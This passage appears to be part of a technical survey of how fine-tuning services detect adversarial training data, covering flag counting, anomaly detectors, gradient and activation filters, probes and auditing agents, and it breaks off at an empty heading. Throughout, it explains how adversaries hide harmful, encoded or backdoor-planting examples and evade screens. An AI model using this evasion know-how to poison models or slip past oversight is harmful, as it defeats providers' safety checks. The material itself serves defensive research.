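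$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{adversarial example}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{honest example}).$$

The detection rate for examples equals the false positive rate, and a more accurate classifier lowers both.

The limit does not apply to tests of the whole file. Suppose one file contains independent coin tosses, while in another the tosses come in pairs, with the second toss of each pair always matching the first. Any single toss is heads half the time in both files, so checking tosses one at a time cannot tell the files apart. Checking them in pairs quickly reveals the difference, because ten pairs of independent tosses would all match only about once in a thousand tries.

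In practice, the assumptions hold only partly. Insecure code is somewhat more suspicious than ordinary code, and most adversarial data probably falls between openly harmful and ordinary. In that range, a provider can screen much better by combining weak evidence from many examples.

### Counting flags

The simplest way to judge a whole file is to count the moderation classifier's flags across it. This works best against openly harmful examples, which an adversary may try to hide in a large, mostly harmless file (dilution).

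If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples, a clean file of 10,000 examples will have about 10 flags by chance. The number of flags approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, so 1.4% of clean files will have 18 or more flags and 0.7% will have 19 or more. A provider that wants to reject no more than 1% of clean files must therefore set its threshold at 19 flags.

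GPT-4o had 74% recall in the test by Yang and colleagues. At that rate, replacing 100 of the harmless examples with harmful ones adds about 74 flags, and the file nearly always fails. Replacing ten adds only seven or eight, which usually leaves the total below 19. The table shows how often the file would fail at 74% recall, at the 40% that OpenAI's moderation tool reached in the same test, and at 10%, which might be realistic for harm that is hard to recognise.

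| Harmful examples in a file of 10,000 | 74% recall | 40% recall | 10% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 30 | over 99% | 80% | 7% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 61% |

With 100 harmful examples, even a poor classifier does fairly well, because it has many chances to flag one. Counting flags makes up for low recall as long as the classifier flags harmful examples clearly more often than harmless ones. If it flags both at 0.1%, as the limit on example-level detection implies for perfectly disguised data, the file fails 0.7% of the time, even if all 10,000 examples are adversarial.

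A larger file can also hide more harmful examples. In a file of 1,000 examples, the classifier raises about one false flag and the threshold falls to 5, so at 74% recall a file with ten harmful examples fails about 99% of the time. In a file of a million, the provider expects about 1,000 false flags and needs a threshold of about 1,074, so 100 harmful examples would escape roughly half the time. The chance variation in false flags grows with the square root of the file's size, so a file a hundred times larger can hide roughly ten times as many harmful examples, though they make up a much smaller share of it.

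Providers cannot assume that a small share of adversarial examples has a small effect on the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* includes a dataset of 1,000 examples of which only 1% were adversarial, and the model trained on it was harmful.

### When the arithmetic fails

The threshold of 19 assumes that false flags are independent and that every honest customer has the same rate. Neither assumption is realistic, and even small departures from them make the threshold much less reliable.

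Real training files are full of near-copies, such as a thousand replies built from the same template. If a classifier wrongly flags a phrase in one, it will probably flag it in the others. Suppose that false flags always come in groups of ten, with one group per file on average. The average number of flags is still 10, but any file with two or more groups now reaches the rejection threshold of 19. The provider therefore rejects 26% of honest files instead of the planned 1%. Removing near-copies before counting fixes much of this problem and takes little compute.

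Differences between customers are harder to deal with. Suppose nine in ten honest customers have a false flag rate of 0.05%, and the tenth, perhaps a crime publisher or a hospital, has a rate of 0.55%. The average is still 0.1%. With files of 10,000 examples, customers in the first group get about 5 false flags each and almost never reach 19. Those in the second get about 55 and almost always do, so about one honest customer in ten fails.

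To bring false positives back to 1%, the provider would have to raise the threshold to about 66. But then, at 74% recall, an adversary whose harmless data was the quiet kind could include about 80 harmful examples and still have an even chance of passing. If the provider knew which group each customer belonged to, it could set the threshold for the quiet group at 12, and the adversary could include only about nine harmful examples for the same chance of passing.

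Actual differences are probably far larger than in this example. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* reports a 10.75% flag rate for ordinary conversations. At that rate, an honest file of 10,000 examples would have about 1,075 flags. A flag count is therefore useful only when compared with the counts for similar files, and much of the difficulty of dataset-level detection is deciding which files are similar.

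### Clusters and patterns across examples

Counting flags ignores where they are in the file. A provider can recover some of this information by looking for clusters among the examples' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

A cluster alone is weak evidence of an attack, because honest data has many clusters. A retailer's support messages, for example, will cluster around deliveries, refunds and lost passwords. But a cluster with an unusually large share of the flags deserves attention. Suppose the file of 10,000 examples falls into ten equal clusters, each expected to have one false flag, and 7 of the file's 16 flags are in the same cluster. The file would pass a simple count, because 16 is well under the threshold of 19. But if false flags are independent, fewer than one clean file in a thousand would have a cluster with seven or more.

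A provider can also check whether parts of the examples depend on each other, such as whether the answers change character when the requests mention a certain subject. This could expose a dataset that teaches a model to behave badly only under some condition. But honest datasets contain such dependence too. A company may want its assistant to answer legal questions differently from all others, and someone has to read the examples to distinguish a sensible rule from a harmful one.

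Testing for many possible patterns also raises the number of false alarms, which accumulate over tests just as they do over examples. To keep the overall false alarm rate near 1% with 100 independent tests, each test can flag only about one honest file in 10,000, and a test that strict will miss weaker patterns. A provider therefore does better with a few well-chosen tests than with every test its engineers can think of.

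Subliminal learning shows how much a pooled test might achieve in favourable conditions. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier tested on distinguishing number lists written by a teacher model with a favourite animal from those written by a control teacher. Its AUC was 0.53, meaning that it would score a random list from the first teacher above one from the second 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reasonably concludes that the lists are not meaningfully separable.

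Whole files might be distinguishable even if single lists are not. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.53 means that their averages lie about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. That difference is too small to be useful for judging a single list. But the average of 10,000 independent scores has a standard error of only a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the averages of two files of that size would differ by more than ten standard errors. This depends on the 0.53 reflecting a real difference. It may be noise, in which case averaging more scores would not help.

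Some evidence suggests that the difference is real, at least in small models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's number lists with artificial ones, drawing each number at random according to how often the teacher began its replies with it. The artificial lists preserved none of the teacher's sequences, yet they kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, depending on the trait and the model. Much of the trait was evidently in the overall frequencies of the numbers, which a screener can find by counting across the whole file but not by reading any single list.

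The classifier had control lists to learn from, but a provider that receives a file of numbers has no control version of it and doesn't know what frequencies to expect from an honest customer. Madl looked for a test that could predict subliminal transfer before training and found none that was reliable for any naturally occurring form of it. Tests that worked for one form could also miss another and give a clean result, which may be worse than having no test because the provider would trust the result.

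### General anomaly detectors

A provider that does not know which pattern to look for can try a general anomaly detector, which learns what most examples look like and gives high scores to those that don't fit. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three of these detectors in September 2026. They hid 100 planted examples among 5,040 harmless ones from a public set of mathematics problems. They ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together, and flagged the most unusual 2% each time to match the share of planted examples.

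The best result came from Context Vector Data Description (CVDD), which learns a set of typical contexts and measures how far each text is from them. Applied to the answers, it found 38.8% of the planted examples, and 36.9% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.378. Applied to the questions alone, it found none. Of the nine combinations of detector and text, five found nothing. Another combination found 40% of the planted examples, but only 2% of its flags were correct, which is no better than flagging examples at random.

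Furukawa and Oprea also used a language model to judge the quality and safety of every example. The judge had a precision of 0.017 and a recall of 0.041. This failure is less surprising, because the judge was given each question-and-answer pair separately, and the planted pairs were ordinary text on the right subject.

This was one dataset and one type of planted example, designed for a purpose other than removing a model's refusals. Other data might be easier. CVDD was also far better than chance, and a provider with reviewers to spare could start with its flags. But the test was easier than a real screen, because the researchers knew the share of planted examples, which a provider would not, and set the cutoff to match. A detector that always flags the most unusual 2% will flag 2% of an honest file too, so the provider cannot use it to decide whether to reject the file. For that, the provider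 needs a fixed cutoff, and setting one requires some idea of how unusual the examples in an honest file tend to be.

Anomaly detectors also depend on the harmful examples being a minority. If all the answers in a file contain insecure code, then insecure code is normal for that file, and a secure answer would be the anomaly.

### Summarising every chunk

A language model can look for patterns that nobody specified in advance, but a large file may be too long for it to read carefully in one go. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, the researchers split the dataset into chunks of 100 examples and had a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, review and report on each chunk for signs of adversarial training. Another instance then combined the reports into a summary with an overall risk assessment.

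A model has the advantage of reading every line. A reviewer who samples 50 examples at random from a file with 1% adversarial examples has a 61% chance of seeing none of them. In the study, adding these summaries helped an automated auditor catch a dataset with 1% adversarial examples that it otherwise tended to miss.

However, the method is closer to example-level detection than it sounds. Under its instructions, the first model must copy out suspicious lines and reply with nothing else. If no line looks suspicious, the report is empty and the second model has nothing in which to find a pattern. The second model would have more information if the first also described the ordinary contents of each chunk, including the subjects, the style of the answers and how often they were wrong. This would probably also produce more false alarms.

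How the provider divides the file also matters. If 0.1% of the examples are adversarial and their order is random, a chunk of 100 will usually contain none, and the first model will rarely get two in the same chunk. Grouping similar examples before splitting the file would put related ones in the same chunk, where a repeated oddity is easier to notice.

### Linking uploads by account

The same reasoning applies across files. An adversary who fails screening will often try again, and may return to fine-tune another model after passing. A provider that judges each upload separately ignores what it learned from the earlier ones.

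The earlier file with 10 harmful examples among 10,000 fails 36% of the time at 74% recall. If the same account uploads five such files with different contents, the chance that at least one fails is about 89%. Pooling the flag counts across the files detects the adversary more often. Five clean files would have about 50 false flags in total, and a threshold of 68 keeps false positives under 1%. The five adversarial files would average about 87 flags and exceed the threshold around 99% of the time.

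Honest customers also upload repeatedly, and their files are rarely independent. A customer may submit the same dataset five times with small corrections. If it has 14 false flags, which is normal for one file of this size, the pooled total is 70 and the account fails. The provider therefore has to count each distinct example only once, which requires keeping the old files or at least fingerprints of their contents.

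A provider with several datasets from one source might find a trait it was not looking for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with a hidden animal preference write datasets for several unrelated tasks, and trained a copy of the same base model on each. The preference changed the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes due to the tasks varied. By putting the most emphasis on changes that were consistent across the datasets, the researchers recovered the preference without knowing in advance what it was. They could then exaggerate it until the model brought up the animal in unrelated conversations.

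So far the evidence covers only animal preferences in a model with 7 billion parameters. The method always returns some consistent change, harmful or not, so someone has to find out what that change does. The method also requires a training run for each dataset, though a fine-tuning service performs those runs anyway.

A provider that links uploads by account will see an adversary with five accounts as five customers, unless payment details, network addresses or overlapping data connect them. Overlapping data is a useful link because an adversary may find it easier to change accounts than to write a new dataset. But matching files across accounts will also connect many innocent people, since thousands of customers start from the same public datasets.

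### No agreed picture of a normal dataset

All of these tests compare an uploaded file with what an honest customer would upload, but pooling more examples doesn't show what that would be. Customers upload contracts, protein data, poems, sensor readings and conversations in languages that few people at the provider can read. A file of only numbers would be bizarre from a law firm but routine from a weather service.

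More examples do not help much because the sample size that matters is the number of honest datasets. A provider with 10,000 jobs a month may have billions of words of training data but only 50 files of medical dialogue in Portuguese. If a test raises no false alarms on those 50, the false positive rate for such files could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below 1%, the provider would need about 300 such files with no false alarms. Sorting customers into narrower groups makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer files in each group.

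The provider also has to be sure that none of its reference files are adversarial. Any adversarial file that has already passed screening will count as normal, and the comparison will then be less likely to flag similar files. Having people review a sample would help, but it is expensive, and many customers would object to strangers reading their data. Promises not to use customers' data for other purposes may rule out some of this work.

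A provider could instead compare each customer's file with the same customer's earlier ones. This would suit a firm that uploads a similar dataset every month, but new customers have no earlier files, and existing customers' data can differ because they change their products or start new projects. The provider could also ask customers to describe what the model is for, then check whether the data fits the description. A mismatch would be a good reason to ask questions, but a match would be weaker evidence that the data is safe, because an adversary writes both the description and the data.

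## Predicting what the data would do to the model

A provider that doesn't reliably know what a normal dataset looks like can instead estimate how the uploaded data would change its model. It can do this before training because it has both the model and the data. Such a screen could find data that damages a model without containing anything harmful.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that models became more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers to which nobody had added anything malicious.

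Later studies found the same effect in newer models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, fine-tuned three open models on 10,000 examples from each collection and tested them on DirectHarm4, a set of openly harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the requests before fine-tuning, over 60% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and over 80% after fine-tuning on Dolly. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that take audio input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings that the researchers chose for this purpose raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from single digits to as much as 87%.

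Some examples do far more damage than others. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Luxi He and colleagues chose 100 harmless examples by their predicted effect on the model. Training on them raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples from the same data. If a small part of a dataset does most of the damage, a provider can remove that part and train on the rest.

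One explanation for the loss is that safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and on a small share of the weights, so a modest change there can undo it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises the research behind this. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on harmless data still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but had become more compliant in general. The greater compliance makes sense because ordinary instruction data consists almost entirely of requests that the assistant fulfils.

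Calling these collections "harmless" is also slightly generous. One of the Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues rated most damaging tells a child how to fake a fever to skip school. Few moderation classifiers would flag it, but it shows an assistant helping with something it perhaps shouldn't.

### Comparing gradients

A gradient describes how the loss on an example, which is the model's error on it, would change if each weight changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to decide how to adjust the weights. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient for an uploaded example $z$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. One training step on $z$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g(z)$. If $u$ is a known unsafe response to some harmful request, its loss after the step is approximately

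$$L(u;\,\theta - \eta g(z)) \approx L(u;\,\theta) - \eta\, g(u)^{\top} g(z).$$

A lower loss on $u$ means the model is more likely to produce $u$. So if $g(u)^{\top} g(z)$ is large and positive, training on $z$ makes the unsafe response more likely, even when $z$ is about a different topic. A gradient filter computes this product for every uploaded example against a collection of unsafe responses, then removes the examples with the highest scores.

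The obstacle used to be cost, because a full gradient contains one number for every weight in the model. Reddy and colleagues reduce it in three ways. They take gradients from a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and only from the last four of its transformer blocks, the stacked units that make up the network. They then multiply each layer's gradient by fixed random matrices, which shrinks it to a 32-by-32 table while roughly preserving the products between gradients. Finally, they approximate the table by two lists of 32 numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that each layer takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity between an uploaded example $z$ and an unsafe response $u$ is then

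$$s(z,u) = \sum_{\ell} \left(a_\ell(z)^{\top} a_\ell(u)\right)\left(b_\ell(z)^{\top} b_\ell(u)\right),$$

where the sum runs over the layers.

In October 2026 they applied this to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples, using 43,469 unsafe responses for comparison. Processing Tulu 3 took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, one GPU would process a file of 10,000 examples in about five minutes, so cost is no longer a good reason for a provider to skip it.

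Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and trained four models on the rest. For comparison, they instead removed 20% at random, the 20% that a language model judged least safe, or the 20% chosen by He's earlier method, which scores an example by its similarity to unsafe responses minus its similarity to safe ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded with GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for text to add to a request.

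| Model | Nothing removed | Random | LLM judge | He's method | New gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The filter did best with every model. It also did best against a second, multi-turn jailbreak, lowering its success rate by three to seven percentage points. Usefulness hardly changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5% on school mathematics, from 40.0% to 41.7% on harder mathematics, and from 45.1% to 45.9% on medical questions.

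These gains are real but modest. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to Qwen's drop of 10.7 points. The comparison with the LLM judge also depends on how much data is removed. Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text, so a judge that must remove 20% of the data soon runs out of such text to remove. When Reddy and colleagues removed only 10% and trained Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate was 35.0% with the judge and 33.7% with the gradient filter, a difference well within the noise. With 40% removed, both filters left the model slightly less safe than no filtering.

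One likely reason is that both filters also remove examples that support safety. The gradient filter removed about 40% of two subsets built around harmful requests, including some plain refusals. A refusal to discuss a crime and an answer about the same crime may have similar gradients because they share a subject.

A provider also needs to judge each file as a whole, but this filter only ranks the examples. It would remove a fifth of an honest customer's data even if nothing was wrong with it.

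### Filtering only when the model fails

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a gradient filter for fine-tuning services. The provider first trains the model on the whole file and runs a safety evaluation. If the model passes, the provider releases it without filtering the data, so most honest customers lose none.

If the model fails, the provider scores every example by its predicted effect on refusals. Hu and colleagues measure the tendency to refuse with

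$$S = \text{logit}_{\text{refuse}} - \text{logit}_{\text{comply}},$$

where the two logits are the model's raw scores for starting its answer to a harmful request with a word typical of refusals or of agreement. Leaving aside the adjustments that the training algorithm makes to gradients, the score of an example $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \nabla_\theta L(x;\theta_0)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0),$$

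where $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. One training step on $x$ changes $S$ by about $-\eta$ times the score, so a high score predicts fewer refusals.

To set the cutoff, the method fits either one or two bell curves to the scores. Two curves suggest that the file mixes two kinds of data, and the cutoff goes between the curves. The provider then trains on the remaining examples and tests the model's safety and usefulness. The provider lowers the cutoff if the model is still unsafe and raises it if the model has become useless. If no cutoff works within a set number of tries, the provider rejects the job.

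In tests with several ordinary datasets and different amounts of harmful data, the success rate of harmful requests stayed below 6%, and the models remained useful. Scoring takes about as much compute as one training pass over the file, and the first cutoff was usually good enough, so the provider typically has to do one extra training run for a failed file.

However, the method scores a file only if the model fine-tuned on it fails the first evaluation. Hu and colleagues assume that the safety evaluation is accurate, and they exclude backdoors and encoded data, which could let a harmful model pass it. The method therefore works well for repairing honest customers' files and catching careless adversaries, but it adds little against someone who can already get past the evaluation.

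### What the first step misses

Both gradient methods predict the effect of a small step from the model's starting weights. Training takes many steps, and some effects appear only later.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. They took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples and compared their gradients with those of harmful answers from models fine-tuned on the insecure code. They report the AUC, the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. With gradients from the misaligned models, the AUC was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. With gradients from the same models before fine-tuning, it fell to 0.431 and 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

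At upload, the provider has only the model from before fine-tuning, so this score would not have identified the insecure code. The result fits the earlier finding that emergent misalignment appears late in training. After training, the provider could use the same comparison to trace bad behaviour to the examples that caused it, but would first have to notice the behaviour.

The signal also transferred unreliably between models. Mistral's gradients worked almost as well on Qwen's harmful answers, with an AUC of 0.832. But Qwen's gradients gave an AUC of only 0.247 on Mistral's answers, much worse than guessing. The Tulu 3 filter transferred better, perhaps because an ordinary example is more directly linked to a general willingness to comply.

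### Measuring the shift towards compliance

Representation filters use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, instead of gradients. Researchers have found that some traits correspond to directions in these activations, and that shifting the activations along such a direction strengthens or weakens the trait. DataShield looks for a direction that corresponds to compliance.

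It starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind, and takes the difference:

$$v_\ell = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{harmful answer}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{refusal}).$$

Some layers distinguish the two kinds of answer better than others. DataShield compares the spread between the two groups, $B_\ell$, with the total spread, which also includes the spread within each group, $W_\ell$:

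$$\text{separation}(\ell) = \frac{v_\ell^{\top} B_\ell\, v_\ell}{v_\ell^{\top} (B_\ell + W_\ell)\, v_\ell}.$$

It uses the layer with the highest value. For each uploaded example, it then measures how much further the customer's answer $y'$ lies in the direction of compliance than the model's own answer $y$ to the same prompt:

$$\text{shift} = \left(h(y') - h(y)\right)^{\top} v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction for the chosen layer, scaled to length one. A large shift means the example would push the model towards compliance. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so DataShield uses the activation at the last token of the prompt instead.

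Zhang and colleagues checked the scores by training Llama 3 8B on different parts of Dolly. After training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, the model gave harmful answers to 91% of DirectHarm4 prompts. The rate was 37% after training on 1,000 random examples and 2% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, compared with 12.75% for the original model.

They also ranked the same data by Llama Guard 3's estimate of the chance that each example was unsafe. The 1,000 examples ranked most unsafe raised the figure to 82.5%, nearly as high as DataShield's, but the 1,000 ranked safest still raised it to 67%, far more than random examples did. Ranking with the classifier could therefore find much of the damaging data in Dolly, but it was useless for identifying safe examples. It was much worse at finding damaging data in Alpaca, so the usual claim that content filters miss this kind of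 data is partly right.

For a more realistic test, they removed the top 20% of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. The table gives the percentage of DirectHarm4 requests that received harmful answers.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered data | Filtered by DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
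| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5 | 78.5 | 51.3 |

Filtering made the model safer in every case, but usually still far less safe than before fine-tuning. A provider with a reasonable safety evaluation would probably have to reject all the models trained on filtered Dolly. Zhang and colleagues give no usefulness scores for the filtered models and no comparison with removing 20% of the examples at random, so it is unclear how much usefulness an honest customer would lose. The loss would also be uneven across tasks, since the highest-scoring examples were concentrated in a few kinds.

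DataShield had the lowest figure of the five filters compared in this test, but the comparison may contain a copying error. The Dolly results for one of the other filters are identical for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to two decimal places, on three benchmarks.

DataShield takes little compute, scoring 10,000 examples in half an hour on one L40 GPU. LARF, another representation filter, took ten minutes, while He's gradient method took three and a half hours. SEAL, which trains a separate model to rank the examples, took 40 hours on two GPUs.

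### Training against the score

These filters still score each example separately, so the limit on example-level detection applies to them too. If an adversary's examples have the same distribution as honest ones, their scores will also have the same distribution.

Evasion should nevertheless be harder here than with a moderation classifier. An adversary can change how a text reads without changing what a model learns from it, which is enough to evade a classifier that scores only the text. But if a score measured exactly how much an example weakened refusals, an adversary could lower it only by making the example less damaging. The adversary can therefore exploit only errors in the predicted effect.

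That difference is large in the published methods, which use the model's starting weights, a limited set of unsafe responses, and a definition of harm that centres on answering requests the model should refuse. They also run on public models with public reference data, so anyone could compute the same scores. A provider can keep its own reference data secret and change it periodically. But scores from a 0.6-billion-parameter model helped filter data for models from other families, which suggests that an adversary could also learn something about a secret score from an open model.

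Reddy et al. and Zhang et al. tested their filters only on public datasets that nobody had designed to evade them. Hu et al. tested against an adversary who mixes harmful data into ordinary data but does not adapt to the score.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested a filter for backdoors against four known attacks, though none of the attacks took the filter into account. Their method treats an example's gradient as a matrix and measures whether its strength is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. It takes the 16 largest singular values, which are the strengths along the main directions, and divides each by their sum to get shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$. It then computes the entropy

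$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j,$$

which is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equal. Examples that plant a backdoor have higher entropy, probably because they must teach the ordinary task and the hidden behaviour at once.

The filter found every planted example in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four attacks, taking 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. It was less precise on one dataset, where the published scores imply it also removed 8% to 10% of the harmless examples. All four attacks taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers. Reddy and colleagues point out that insecure code has neither a trigger nor a fixed response of this kind, so the result is encouraging only for a narrow class of attack.

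At least one filter for image data has been tested against attackers who adapt, with mixed results. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters paired images and text, held two of three adapted attacks to a success rate of 9% or less, but adapting the third made it harder to detect without weakening it. *SAGE* (2026), which removes images similar to known bad ones, does not claim to withstand an attacker who knows its reference examples. It suggests that some ways of lowering the similarity would also make each planted image less effective, but leaves testing this to future work.

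### Probes on the model in use

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The provider flags a prompt when the probability exceeds a threshold. Because the model has already computed the activations in order to answer, the extra cost is tiny.

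*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests probes on models fine-tuned to take harmful requests and give harmful answers in encoded form. The encoded text looks harmless or meaningless to a moderation classifier. The probes check each prompt sent to the fine-tuned model, so they complement upload screening but cannot replace it.

The paper introduces CIFR, a benchmark of fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The benign models cover general conversation, protein science, and questions and answers copied from stronger models or exams. The harmful ones use seven encodings. The researchers trained one probe on activations from many fine-tuned models, including models that used four of the encodings. They held out the other three encodings for testing. Two are related to encodings in the training set, and the third is from a family absent from that set.

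They compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation tool, a version of Claude that looked out for encoded messages, and the fine-tuned model itself, prompted to judge whether the input was safe. The table shows the lowest and highest percentage accuracy in each group. For the harmful models, accuracy is the detection rate.

| Monitor | Benign models | Harmful models, four encodings used to train the probe | Harmful models, three held-out encodings |
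|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 65.9–99.8 | 0 | 0–0.2 |
| Claude | 83.0–99.7 | 45.8–100 | 80.7–100 |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 86.0–99.9 | 87.4–99.9 | 88.5–99.7 |
| Probe | 99.6–100 | 100 | 96.8–99.5 |

The paper reports that the probe's average detection rate is over 99%, but the average for the held-out encodings is 98.5%. The lowest rate, 96.8%, was for an encoding related to some in the training set, while the rate for the family with no relatives there was 99.5%. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly, and adding a single family of encodings to its training data improved it greatly. This is reassuring for a provider that has some examples of encoded attacks, though seven encodings are a small sample of the possible ones.

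The false positive rate is harder to establish. The paper calls it "low to moderate", while the accuracy on benign models suggests 0.4% at most. However, the researchers also sent harmful requests to the benign models, so the accuracy figures may reflect misses as well as false alarms. This is likely because the moderation tool was only about 70% accurate on most of the benign models. If all its errors were false alarms, it would have flagged nearly a third of ordinary prompts, but other tests put its false positive rate at around 2%.

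Even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a business that sends 10,000 prompts a day would get about 40 false flags. An adversary who sends mainly encoded harmful requests would have nearly every prompt flagged, so the share of flagged prompts on each account would quickly distinguish the two.

An adversary might also train against a probe, because the fine-tuning data changes the activations the probe reads. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks. They also left the attack by Davies and colleagues, which uses only harmless-looking answers, for future work.

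In one of their experiments, they trained a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained another on what was left, repeating the process hundreds of times. The first 100 probes classified the test prompts perfectly, and later ones did better than chance until about the 300th. An adversary who hid the harmful signal from one probe would therefore not necessarily hide it from another. But the result also means that a provider with a single probe checks only one of many directions that could carry the signal, and nobody has measured how many probes would be enough.

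### Limiting the damage during training

A provider can also change the training itself, so that harmful examples that get past a screen have less effect. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, first make the model's safety training harder to undo, then give each example in a training batch a weight based on

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(\text{refusal} \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the customer's answer $y$ or to a standard refusal. If the model would much rather refuse, the example gets little weight. In tests on four tasks with a share of harmful examples mixed in, the average rate of harmful answers was 7.0%, compared with 33.6% for ordinary training, and accuracy on the tasks was slightly higher. On general instructions, though, the rate was still 24%. The weighting also depends on the model recognising an example as something to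 refuse, so it would probably do little about insecure code or encoded text.

Earlier defences of this type have done badly against attackers who adapt. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested two of them, Booster and Vaccine, against attackers who could change the training procedure as well as the data, and most of the attacks succeeded. Customers of an ordinary fine-tuning service do not have that much control, but Tinker's customers come closer to it because they can supply their own loss functions.

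## Auditing agents that compare the model before and after training

After training, the provider can give the original model and the customer's version the same prompt and compare the answers. As with any safety evaluation, the hard part is choosing prompts that bring out the bad behaviour.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini, October 2025) describes an auditing agent, a language model that has tools and decides for itself what to examine next. The agent reads the customer's dataset, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider can then hold back any job that scores above a cutoff.

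### How an audit works

Egler and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, with no extra training for the task. They did not use the larger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. The auditor's instructions define a score of 0 to 2 as safe behavior by the fine-tuned model throughout, and 9 or 10 as severe and systematic failures. They mention no particular attack so that they remain useful against new ones.

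The auditor can view the dataset one example at a time or request the chunk-by-chunk summaries described earlier. It can send a prompt to both models and compare the replies. It can run HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, to count how many get harmful answers. It can also adapt the benchmark's prompts to resemble the training data, and it can write and run Python code. It can use these tools in any order and any number of times, typically for about 20 turns.

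An auditor that reads the training data first learns which behaviour to test for. In one audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to under 1% of the unmodified benchmark prompts. After the auditor adapted the prompts to a pattern it found in the training data, the rate of harmful answers rose to 31%. For another fine-tuned model, the rate rose from 10% to 84%, while the original model, before fine-tuning, gave no harmful answers to the same adapted prompts.

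An adversary cannot easily keep this clue out of the file, because a model usually has to learn from the data when to misbehave, and the provider has the same data. The auditor could also work out some encodings from the examples, question the fine-tuned model in the same encoding and decode its reply. Egler and colleagues consider this their most promising result, since encoded data had got past both content moderation and ordinary safety evaluations.

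### Results by set of tools

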